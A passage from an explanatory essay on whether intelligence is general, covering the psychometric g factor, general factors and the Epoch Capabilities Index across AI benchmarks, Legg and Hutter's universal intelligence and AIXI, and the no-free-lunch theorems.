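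This is the most direct evidence for any of the four explanations, but it concerns only two of many abilities. The explanations are also partly compatible, since two tests could share executive processes while the abilities they measure also strengthen each other as they develop.

### Is g a thing or a statistic?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in g of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He gave the example of quantities that had all risen over ten years, including his own age, the population of Mexico and the weight of his pet turtle, which would have a strong but meaningless common factor. He also pointed out that analysts can rotate the factors, describing the same correlations along different axes, so that several separate abilities replace g. Defenders of g answer that these abilities usually correlate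 with one another, so g reappears one level higher, as it does in CHC theory. This does not settle Gould's question about what causes g.

Shalizi states the charge more precisely. Whenever a set of measurements all correlate positively, algebra guarantees a factor on which they all load positively. The factor's size is unremarkable too. When he generated random tables of positive correlations between five variables, one factor described 47% of the variance on average. A similar analysis of car models gives a general factor of bigness, which correlates with price, weight and horsepower, but nobody would look for a mechanism in the car that produces it.

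Shalizi also argues that the positive manifold is partly circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous reply, objects that people who tried to build tests of independent abilities should then have succeeded, but some of the best psychometricians tried and failed. Spearman's data also count against the argument, because in 1904 there was no accepted intelligence test for school marks and pitch discrimination to agree with. Shalizi's charge still has some basis, because *g versus c* reports that correlations between test items are often low, zero or negative, and suggests that designers remove such "rotten apples" from later versions.

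If g depended mainly on the choices of test designers, different batteries should yield different g factors. *Still just 1 g* (2008) compared five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Many of the tests involved perception or dexterity and few were verbal, but the g factors from the different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more. The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks. Its lowest correlation with another battery's g factor was 0.77.

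This result shows that g isn't arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that g has a single cause. If every test in two batteries of 20 correlates at 0.5 with every other, people's total scores on the two batteries will correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95, whatever causes the correlations between tests. Thomson's bonds could produce those correlations as well as mental energy could. Kovacs and Conway reject a general ability but accept that diverse batteries yield much the same g.

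The other main reply is that g predicts outcomes beyond the tests themselves. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among these outcomes. Kaufman (2012) found an average correlation of 0.83 between a general factor from cognitive tests and one from tests of school achievement. Differences in test scores also last, with about half of the variance stable from age 11 to about 80, according to an article in The Psychologist.

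Gould's comparison understates how useful g is, because a turtle's weight predicts nothing of the kind. But an index can predict a great deal without being a cause. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which combines facts such as income and education. A high income is part of what gives someone high socioeconomic status, not a result of it. Psychologists call a variable of this sort formative. A reflective variable instead stands for something that exists independently and causes the scores. Gould and Shalizi are right that factor analysis cannot show g to be reflective, but g is still robust and useful, as their opponents say, and it could be so whether it is formative or reflective.

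### Differences between people and mechanisms within them

Even if researchers found a convincing cause of g, it would explain why people differ, but not necessarily how any of them thinks. If everyone had the same working memory, it would contribute nothing to g, although every test might depend on it. A population of identical people would have no g, however intelligent they were.

Correlations across a group can also fail to hold within individual members. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes research on fear and avoidance in which people who were more afraid avoided more. When the researchers followed individuals over time, some showed no such link, and a few avoided less when they were more afraid.

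Researchers can test one person every day and see whether good days for memory are also good days for reasoning. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) reports that g seems to account for far less of the variance in one person's scores over time than it does between people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* suggests that this is because many of the things that make people differ from one another vary much less within a single person. An adult's genes and years of schooling, for instance, don't change from day to day. A common mechanism could still exist, because one that never changed would have no effect on daily ups and downs, but these results mean that nobody can infer it from g alone.

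Saying that a person has a high g doesn't explain why they do well in both vocabulary and reasoning, unless someone has independently identified what g is. A single machine has no g of its own either. Researchers can calculate g for AI only by comparing many systems, and it would describe how those systems differ.

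## Whether AI systems have a general factor

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers replace the people in the analysis with AI models and the mental tests with benchmarks. The calculation is the same, but the samples differ. Unlike schoolchildren of the same age, many language models are slightly altered copies of other models, and one sample can contain systems built six years apart. A few companies make most of the famous models. Developers also know many of the benchmarks in advance and can train their models to do well on them.

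### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls it the first study of its kind. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than is usual among people. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, with comprehension and language modelling (predicting text) each accounting for nearly a third of the total and reasoning for about a sixth. The team, which included Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". However, the sample was small for this method, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

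David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor instead, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores on 12 tests, a figure that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* quotes. A smaller factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

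Gignac had earlier proposed that "AGI" should refer to this pattern of positive correlations, however able the systems are. Even very weak models could then count as AGI, which is far from what most people mean by the term. In their study, Ilić and Gignac used "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The three factors in the first study correlate with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. The average correlation of 0.56 among its 27 scores also guarantees a large first principal component. With equal weights, as in the last section's example, the weighted sum of the scores has a variance of 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6 out of 27, so the first principal component must account for at least 57% of the variance. The researchers chose to divide the common variance among three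 factors.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models to predict performance from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, without training a series of models themselves. They found that a small number of underlying capabilities could describe performance on many benchmarks, and that families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. Results on simpler benchmarks were enough to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

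*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) again found only one component large enough to pass a conventional cut-off, but it had complete data for just 19 models on five benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such studies reach conflicting results partly because factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

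### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the common dimension to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and the index borrows their solution, item response theory. Its formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

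expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. By the same formula, a model with a capability of 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is of little use for comparing models at that level.

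Epoch uses a computer program to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. If models that took both of two benchmarks did worse on the second, the program rates the second as harder and raises its capability estimate for a model that took only that one. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. This version cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

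In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, had set a record score of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. In the October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed Claude Opus 5.5 also at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since tied Fable 5.2 for the top score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

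The formula gives each model only one C, so the index assumes a single dimension and cannot be evidence that one exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides better evidence through a principal component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. But many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the most similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

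The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer as an agent but bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

Later models still differ in this way. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's gap in mathematics may be narrowing, while its advantage in software remains. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives early estimates of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point difference between the two subjects corresponds to about five months of progress at the recent rate.

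Rankings also depend on which benchmarks go into an index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 about two points above GPT-6 Astra, whereas Epoch AI gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable. The distances between models are even less certain. Epoch treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that a capability scale may give only the order of models. This seems right, because the equal spacing comes from the curve in Epoch's formula. A different curve could fit the same scores and preserve the models' order but change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

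### What one factor could mean

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

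Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would need less of that data if skills carried over freely. But the data might also improve models at many other tasks.

A sample that covers several years can produce a general factor even if the abilities are separate. Suppose skill at poetry and skill at algebra are unrelated among models released in the same year, and each has a variance of 1. Suppose also that both averages rise steadily from year to year, by enough to add 1 to each variance when we pool the years. Half of the variance in each skill then comes from the shared rise, so the two skills correlate at 0.5. Four such skills would give the same table of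 correlations as the examples in the last section.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its data. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, but one benchmark covers models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order.

Age is a poorer explanation of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found, because the middle half of their models by submission date were submitted within about 99 days of each other. Size does not explain most of the factor either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accounted for 25% of the variance in the factor. Training compute and data could explain some of the rest, since two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. But even a perfect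 correlation with compute would not show which of Epoch's two worlds is the real one, because extra compute might strengthen one general ability or let a model learn more separate things.

Related models create a different problem because they aren't independent cases. If someone makes 100 slightly altered copies of a strong model and 100 of a weak one, every benchmark will separate the two groups, and a factor analysis will find one very large factor even though there are really only two cases. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reassuring. But their strictest filter compared the models' names and sizes, so two descendants of the same model could both remain if their names were different enough.

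The choice of benchmarks probably matters less than one might expect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category, so the general dimension is not just a result of repeating similar tests. Still, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are widely used and economically valuable, and developers have good reasons to improve on all of them.

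The choice of models matters more. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A sample with many such programs would have much weaker correlations, and perhaps some negative ones. The general factor therefore describes systems that their makers intended to be general. It is good evidence that some of these systems are better than others across a wide range of tasks, but weak evidence that a single ability is the reason.

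### IQ tests and measurement invariance

News reports sometimes give an IQ for a chatbot. A person with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of the people whose scores set the norm. A chatbot that answers as many questions correctly gets the same score, but the score may not mean the same thing. We can infer a person's broader abilities from a few puzzles because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Researchers would have to establish separately that chatbots show this pattern.

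A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. It can have construct validity for one group but not for another. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Without measurement invariance, equal scores from members of different groups do not imply equal ability.

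For example, the digit-span test, in which a person repeats a list of numbers, measures short-term memory because the list is gone by the time the person answers. A language model still has the list in its input and only needs to copy it. Ilić and Gignac found no established test of memory span for language models, and suggested that the amount of text a model can take in at once might be a rough substitute. Puzzles have a similar weakness if they appeared in the training text with their answers, because a person would have to solve them while a model could recall them.

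Even tests written for AI do not always measure what their labels suggest. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Ilić and Gignac classified it as a test of fluid reasoning, but in Burnell and colleagues' data it loaded 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning. Two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor, while a test for social bias had one of the strongest loadings. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason to avoid a biased answer.

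Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so one scale of difficulty cannot be right for both. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability, but the index rates benchmarks by how difficult they are for language models. A score of 150 means that a model is level with GPT-5 and does not correspond to a human IQ of 150.

Human test scores matter partly because they predict performance at work. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, giving them about as much context as a new employee would have. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The best models were good at coding and data analysis and weaker at designing informative experiments. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra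 at real work?* that the two new leaders of the index also fell short of the standard for an employee. The index may roughly predict which models will do better at such work, but a model with a record score may still be unable to do the job.

### Evidence for a general ability in one system

Evidence for a general ability inside one system has to come from experiments on that system, not from correlations between systems. The most direct experiment would be to train a model further on one skill and then test it on skills the new training data did not cover. If one ability underlies them all, they should all improve. Training may not always have this effect. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Those models differed in other ways too, so an experiment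 would have to compare the same model before and after training.

Researchers can also switch off parts of a model's network, much as brain damage can remove some of a person's abilities. If losing one part weakened mathematics, translation and planning equally, that part might contain a general mechanism. But it might just do something basic, such as passing on the input, so researchers would need to find out what it did.

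A third approach is to test models on unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark unlike anything in the training data and checking whether it correlates with general capability, though outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. The strategy game Slay the Spire 2 is fairly close to such a benchmark because it only came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart, while top human players win about 95%. Astra can evidently play a game it knows relatively little about, but some of its skill may come from the first Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old.

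Researchers could study one model without comparing it with others by using scales of task demands, such as those of the ADeLe project. They would rate each task for how much reasoning, knowledge or attention it requires, then find the level on each scale at which the model starts to fail. If a single overall level predicted the model's results on new tasks as well as the separate levels did, that would be evidence for one general ability. Much better predictions from the separate levels would suggest that the model has several abilities.

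## Intelligence as reaching goals across all environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula they call universal intelligence. It gives an absolute score to any agent, whether a person, an octopus or a program.

### Building the formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns $1. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An agent that keeps count of the heads can also do well if the coins are biased.

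The agent learns what its goal is from the reward. If a designer built the goal in, the agent would only ever have that one. People can have a goal explained to them in words, but dogs can't, so trainers use treats. Similarly, the agent always tries to collect reward, and each environment sets a different goal by rewarding different things.

We can measure an agent's success in one environment by adding up its rewards, but which of two agents does better may depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards, for example by 5% per turn, but an agent with that rate would hardly plan more than 20 turns ahead.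 Legg and Hutter did not want their measure to depend on a choice of discount rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They define V(π, μ) as the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, with no time limit.

The formula covers every computable environment, meaning every one for which a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. These environments can involve chance, and no known law of physics is uncomputable, so the set plausibly includes the real world. Legg and Hutter made the set this large so that agents would score higher for doing well in a wide range of environments. For example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would not.

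Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment constantly has to choose between hypotheses like these, and the measure should, on average, give it a higher score for choosing the simpler one.

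Kolmogorov complexity, written K, makes "simple" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of environment μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, since a bit has two possible values, so the weight is 2 to the power of −K(μ). The universal intelligence of agent π is the weighted sum over all the environments:

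Υ(π) = Σμ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. If it gives full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will succeed. The weights depend on complexity because the agent has to choose between hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that turn out to be irrelevant to the reward.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better in almost every environment. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which misses even trivial patterns outside chess. Remembering two turns instead of one raises the score, and so does planning two turns ahead. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms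 might score about as high as people.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises the measure is AIXI, whose name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi). It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by the formula. After each observation, it shifts weight away from the hypotheses that predicted the observation badly. It then takes the action that would lead to the most reward over all possible futures, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

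No computer could run AIXI, because calculating K exactly is impossible. Its top score also doesn't independently support the measure, since Hutter described AIXI first and the formula for universal intelligence developed from his equations for it. AIXI is useful as a precise description of what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation.

### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist collects a reward of 1 in the first and 0.2 in each of the others. A generalist collects 0.6 in all three.

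| Agent | Rewards | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The specialist wins with the first set of weights and loses badly with the second, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. The weights could change because K depends on which computer runs the programs. Theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and they differ much as programming languages do. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is one word long. Anyone using the formula has to choose a reference machine, and a different choice could make the third environment the simplest and the first the most complex.

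Legg and Hutter knew this and pointed to a theorem that limits the effect. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the example, a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the order.

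The theorem is more useful for prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff invented a method that uses the same kind of weights to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, because the method receives the right answer after every guess. AIXI, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can keep AIXI following a foolish policy. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data, and AIXI's prior is its set of starting weights. For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, we can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell", as soon as it deviates. On a suitably rigged reference machine, this environment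 is so simple that it gets 99% of the weight. AIXI then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never discovers that there is no hell, because an agent that follows the policy sees the same things whether or not hell exists.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the policy gets only one in three predictions right in a game with two possible answers, a dogmatic AIXI will do the same, which is worse than tossing a coin. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would not be bound to the policy, because threats about later rewards could not deter it.

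Universal intelligence uses the same weights, so it has the same problem. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score almost as low as possible on another. They also proved that any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine. The weights didn't affect the generalist's score in the example because it did equally well everywhere, but no real agent does. If an agent has a definite first move, some computable environment punishes exactly that move forever, and some reference machine gives that environment nearly all the weight.

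Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to say which machines are natural. We could insist on short translators to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. The rule also might not exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on the machine in the example above takes at most seven extra bits, and the translator in the other direction can be short too if the policy is simple.

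Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They did not prove this, though it may well be true of the machines anyone would choose in practice. The formula was supposed to use a principle, rather than arbitrary decisions, to set how much each task counts. But arbitrary decisions still enter through the choice of reference machine, where they are harder to notice.

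### Other objections

Nobody can calculate the score, which is an obvious objection to the definition. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does something, we would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them. This is a good reply, provided that practical tests can approximate the score.

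The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of their definition. It penalises an agent that needs many turns to learn, but not one that thinks for a thousand years between turns. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that this makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since a program could try every possibility. In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, which discounts later rewards, even a table that lists AIXI's actions for enough opening turns scores almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter would accept that result, as they did for Block's conversation machine, and treat efficiency as a separate and important quantity. But engineers cannot use a measure that leaves out efficiency to tell which of two real systems makes better use of the same computer.

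Reward raises a different problem, because the universe does not come with rewards, and in people the sense of pain or satisfaction is internal. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They keep the reward outside the agent because an agent that controlled its own reward could just give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They also argue that if an agent pursued no goal, nobody could observe its intelligence. That justifies testing agents on goals, but an agent that was able to do the task could still score low because it failed to work out what the reward was for.

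The most serious of these objections is that the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. Many of these can't distinguish between agents, because they always give the same reward. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, so even perfect performance in it would have no visible effect on the score, and a genius who was careless in simple environments would score badly.

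*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because an agent that starts with knowledge of the Earth would drive better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) answers this objection, though not the one about the weights, by arguing that if AIXI first receives all the training data that the specialised systems had, it will eventually outperform them as the range of tasks grows.

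*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, and there is good reason to be suspicious of that appeal. Occam's razor is a rule for what an agent should believe when it does not know which environment it is in. It does not follow that success in simple environments matters more to the people judging the agent, who usually know a good deal about where they will use it. Equal weights would be no better, and the no-free-lunch theorem would apply to them, though it does not apply to Legg and Hutter's unequal weights. People who want to know how well a system will do on Earth have good reason to choose weights that reflect life on Earth instead.

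### Turning the definition into a test

José Hernández-Orallo built a test on similar ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and grades each sequence by a computable relative of K called Kt. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs for a million steps counts as about 20 bits longer. People's scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. However, other researchers showed in 2003 that a fairly simple program could do well on IQ tests, which suggested that sequence puzzles alone were not enough to measure intelligence. The C-test also requires no planning, because the answers do not affect what comes next.

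Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed the anytime intelligence test to measure planning too, in any kind of agent and at any speed. They replaced K with a version of Kt based on the environment's slowest response, to avoid waits of hours between observations. They excluded environments with dead ends, where nothing the agent does can change its reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and they balanced every environment so that an agent acting at random averages zero. Otherwise a fast but stupid agent could score highly just by making more moves.

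The test starts with very simple environments and short time limits, then adapts both to how well the agent does. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. An agent could try to cheat by making one random move and, if the reward was good, stopping to keep its high average. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a scoring rule under which the average sinks towards zero if the agent stops acting.

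In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version, without the adaptive part, on 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. Each person moved between coloured squares on a screen while two other characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards behind them. Nobody told the players which was which. Both characters followed a repeating pattern, so players who worked it out could collect the positive rewards and avoid the negative ones. The seven exercises had three to nine squares each and 350 moves in total.

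The people were compared with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, though the effect was stronger for Q-learning.

The comparison somewhat favoured the algorithm, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best one for this kind of task. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference. But a good test of general intelligence should show a large gap between a PhD student and Q-learning, which only updates a table of numbers. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent either, and concluded that their test was probably not general enough. They suspected that the choice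 of environments was the problem. Giving most of the weight to simple environments leaves little room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with other agents, which people are good at.

The researchers trusted their prior judgment that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so they blamed the test. Someone who treated the formula as definitive could have concluded instead that people are not especially intelligent by a universal standard, a possibility Legg and Hutter had raised themselves. The researchers' choice was reasonable, particularly because they had simplified the environments so much, but it means they were still using ordinary judgments about intelligence to decide whether the mathematical test was any good.

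The next step was to add other agents. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) tested several learning algorithms in environments where they had to cooperate or compete with agents of varying ability. An environment with a clever opponent can be hard even if its rules are simple.

### Formal successors

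The theory also has a problem with other agents. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same kind of weighted mixture of programs to develop a framework for several agents that learn about one another.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) tries to define intelligence more broadly than in terms of reward. It treats intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, as when someone who has seen several cats draws another. Legg and Hutter's measure is a special case in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment" and the reward signal is used to score how close each attempt comes. The broader definition covers abilities that are hard to describe as earning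 reward, but someone still has to decide which concepts count and how much weight each gets.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test that uses language models as its reference and is meant for systems above human level.

*From AGI to ASI* uses the original measure more loosely, as a scale that runs from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI. The paper argues that because the scale is continuous, we don't need to say exactly where AGI begins. This is a fair use of an idealised measure, and it works well for systems that are far apart. But the scale gives no definite order for two systems with different strengths, such as the specialist and the generalist, until someone chooses a reference machine.

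## The argument that no intelligence can be general

If every possible problem counted equally, no method of solving them would be better than any other on average. Some researchers conclude from this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, that general intelligence is impossible. Others reach a similar conclusion by arguing that humans are specialists who cannot see their own limits.

### The theorems

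There are two main theorems, one about learning and one about search. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered a learner that sees some examples with their correct labels and has to guess the labels of the rest. The target f is the full list of correct labels, the training set d is the part the learner sees, and the cost C is the share of unseen examples that it gets wrong. If there are finitely many examples and every possible target is equally likely, then for any learners A and B and any training set d:

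E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B)

E(C | d, A) is learner A's average cost over all the targets that agree with the training set d. With two possible labels the average is always 1/2, so no learner does better than tossing a coin. The theorem excludes the training examples because a learner could get those right just by remembering them.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. Imagine an algorithm that looks for the highest point in a landscape by checking one location at a time. It can use everything it has found to decide where to look next, and it never checks the same location twice. Here f gives the height of every location, and y is the list of heights found after m checks. If the numbers of locations and possible heights are finite, then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

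Σf P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σf P(y | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over every possible landscape. Each list of heights occurs equally often whichever algorithm we use, so any score based on those heights has the same average for every algorithm. On average, an algorithm that always heads uphill is no better at finding the summit than one that always heads downhill.

### A small case

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, A, B and C, and each is either safe (0) or poisonous (1). A learner finds out the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One possible rule is to guess the same label for C if A and B match, and 0 if they don't.

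| A and B | C | Guess for C | Right? | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, the rule is right half the time, and so is every other rule. The learner can see four different things (00, 01, 10 or 11), and in each case C could be either safe or poisonous. Any guess is right in exactly one of those two possibilities, so each of the 16 possible rules gives four right answers out of eight.

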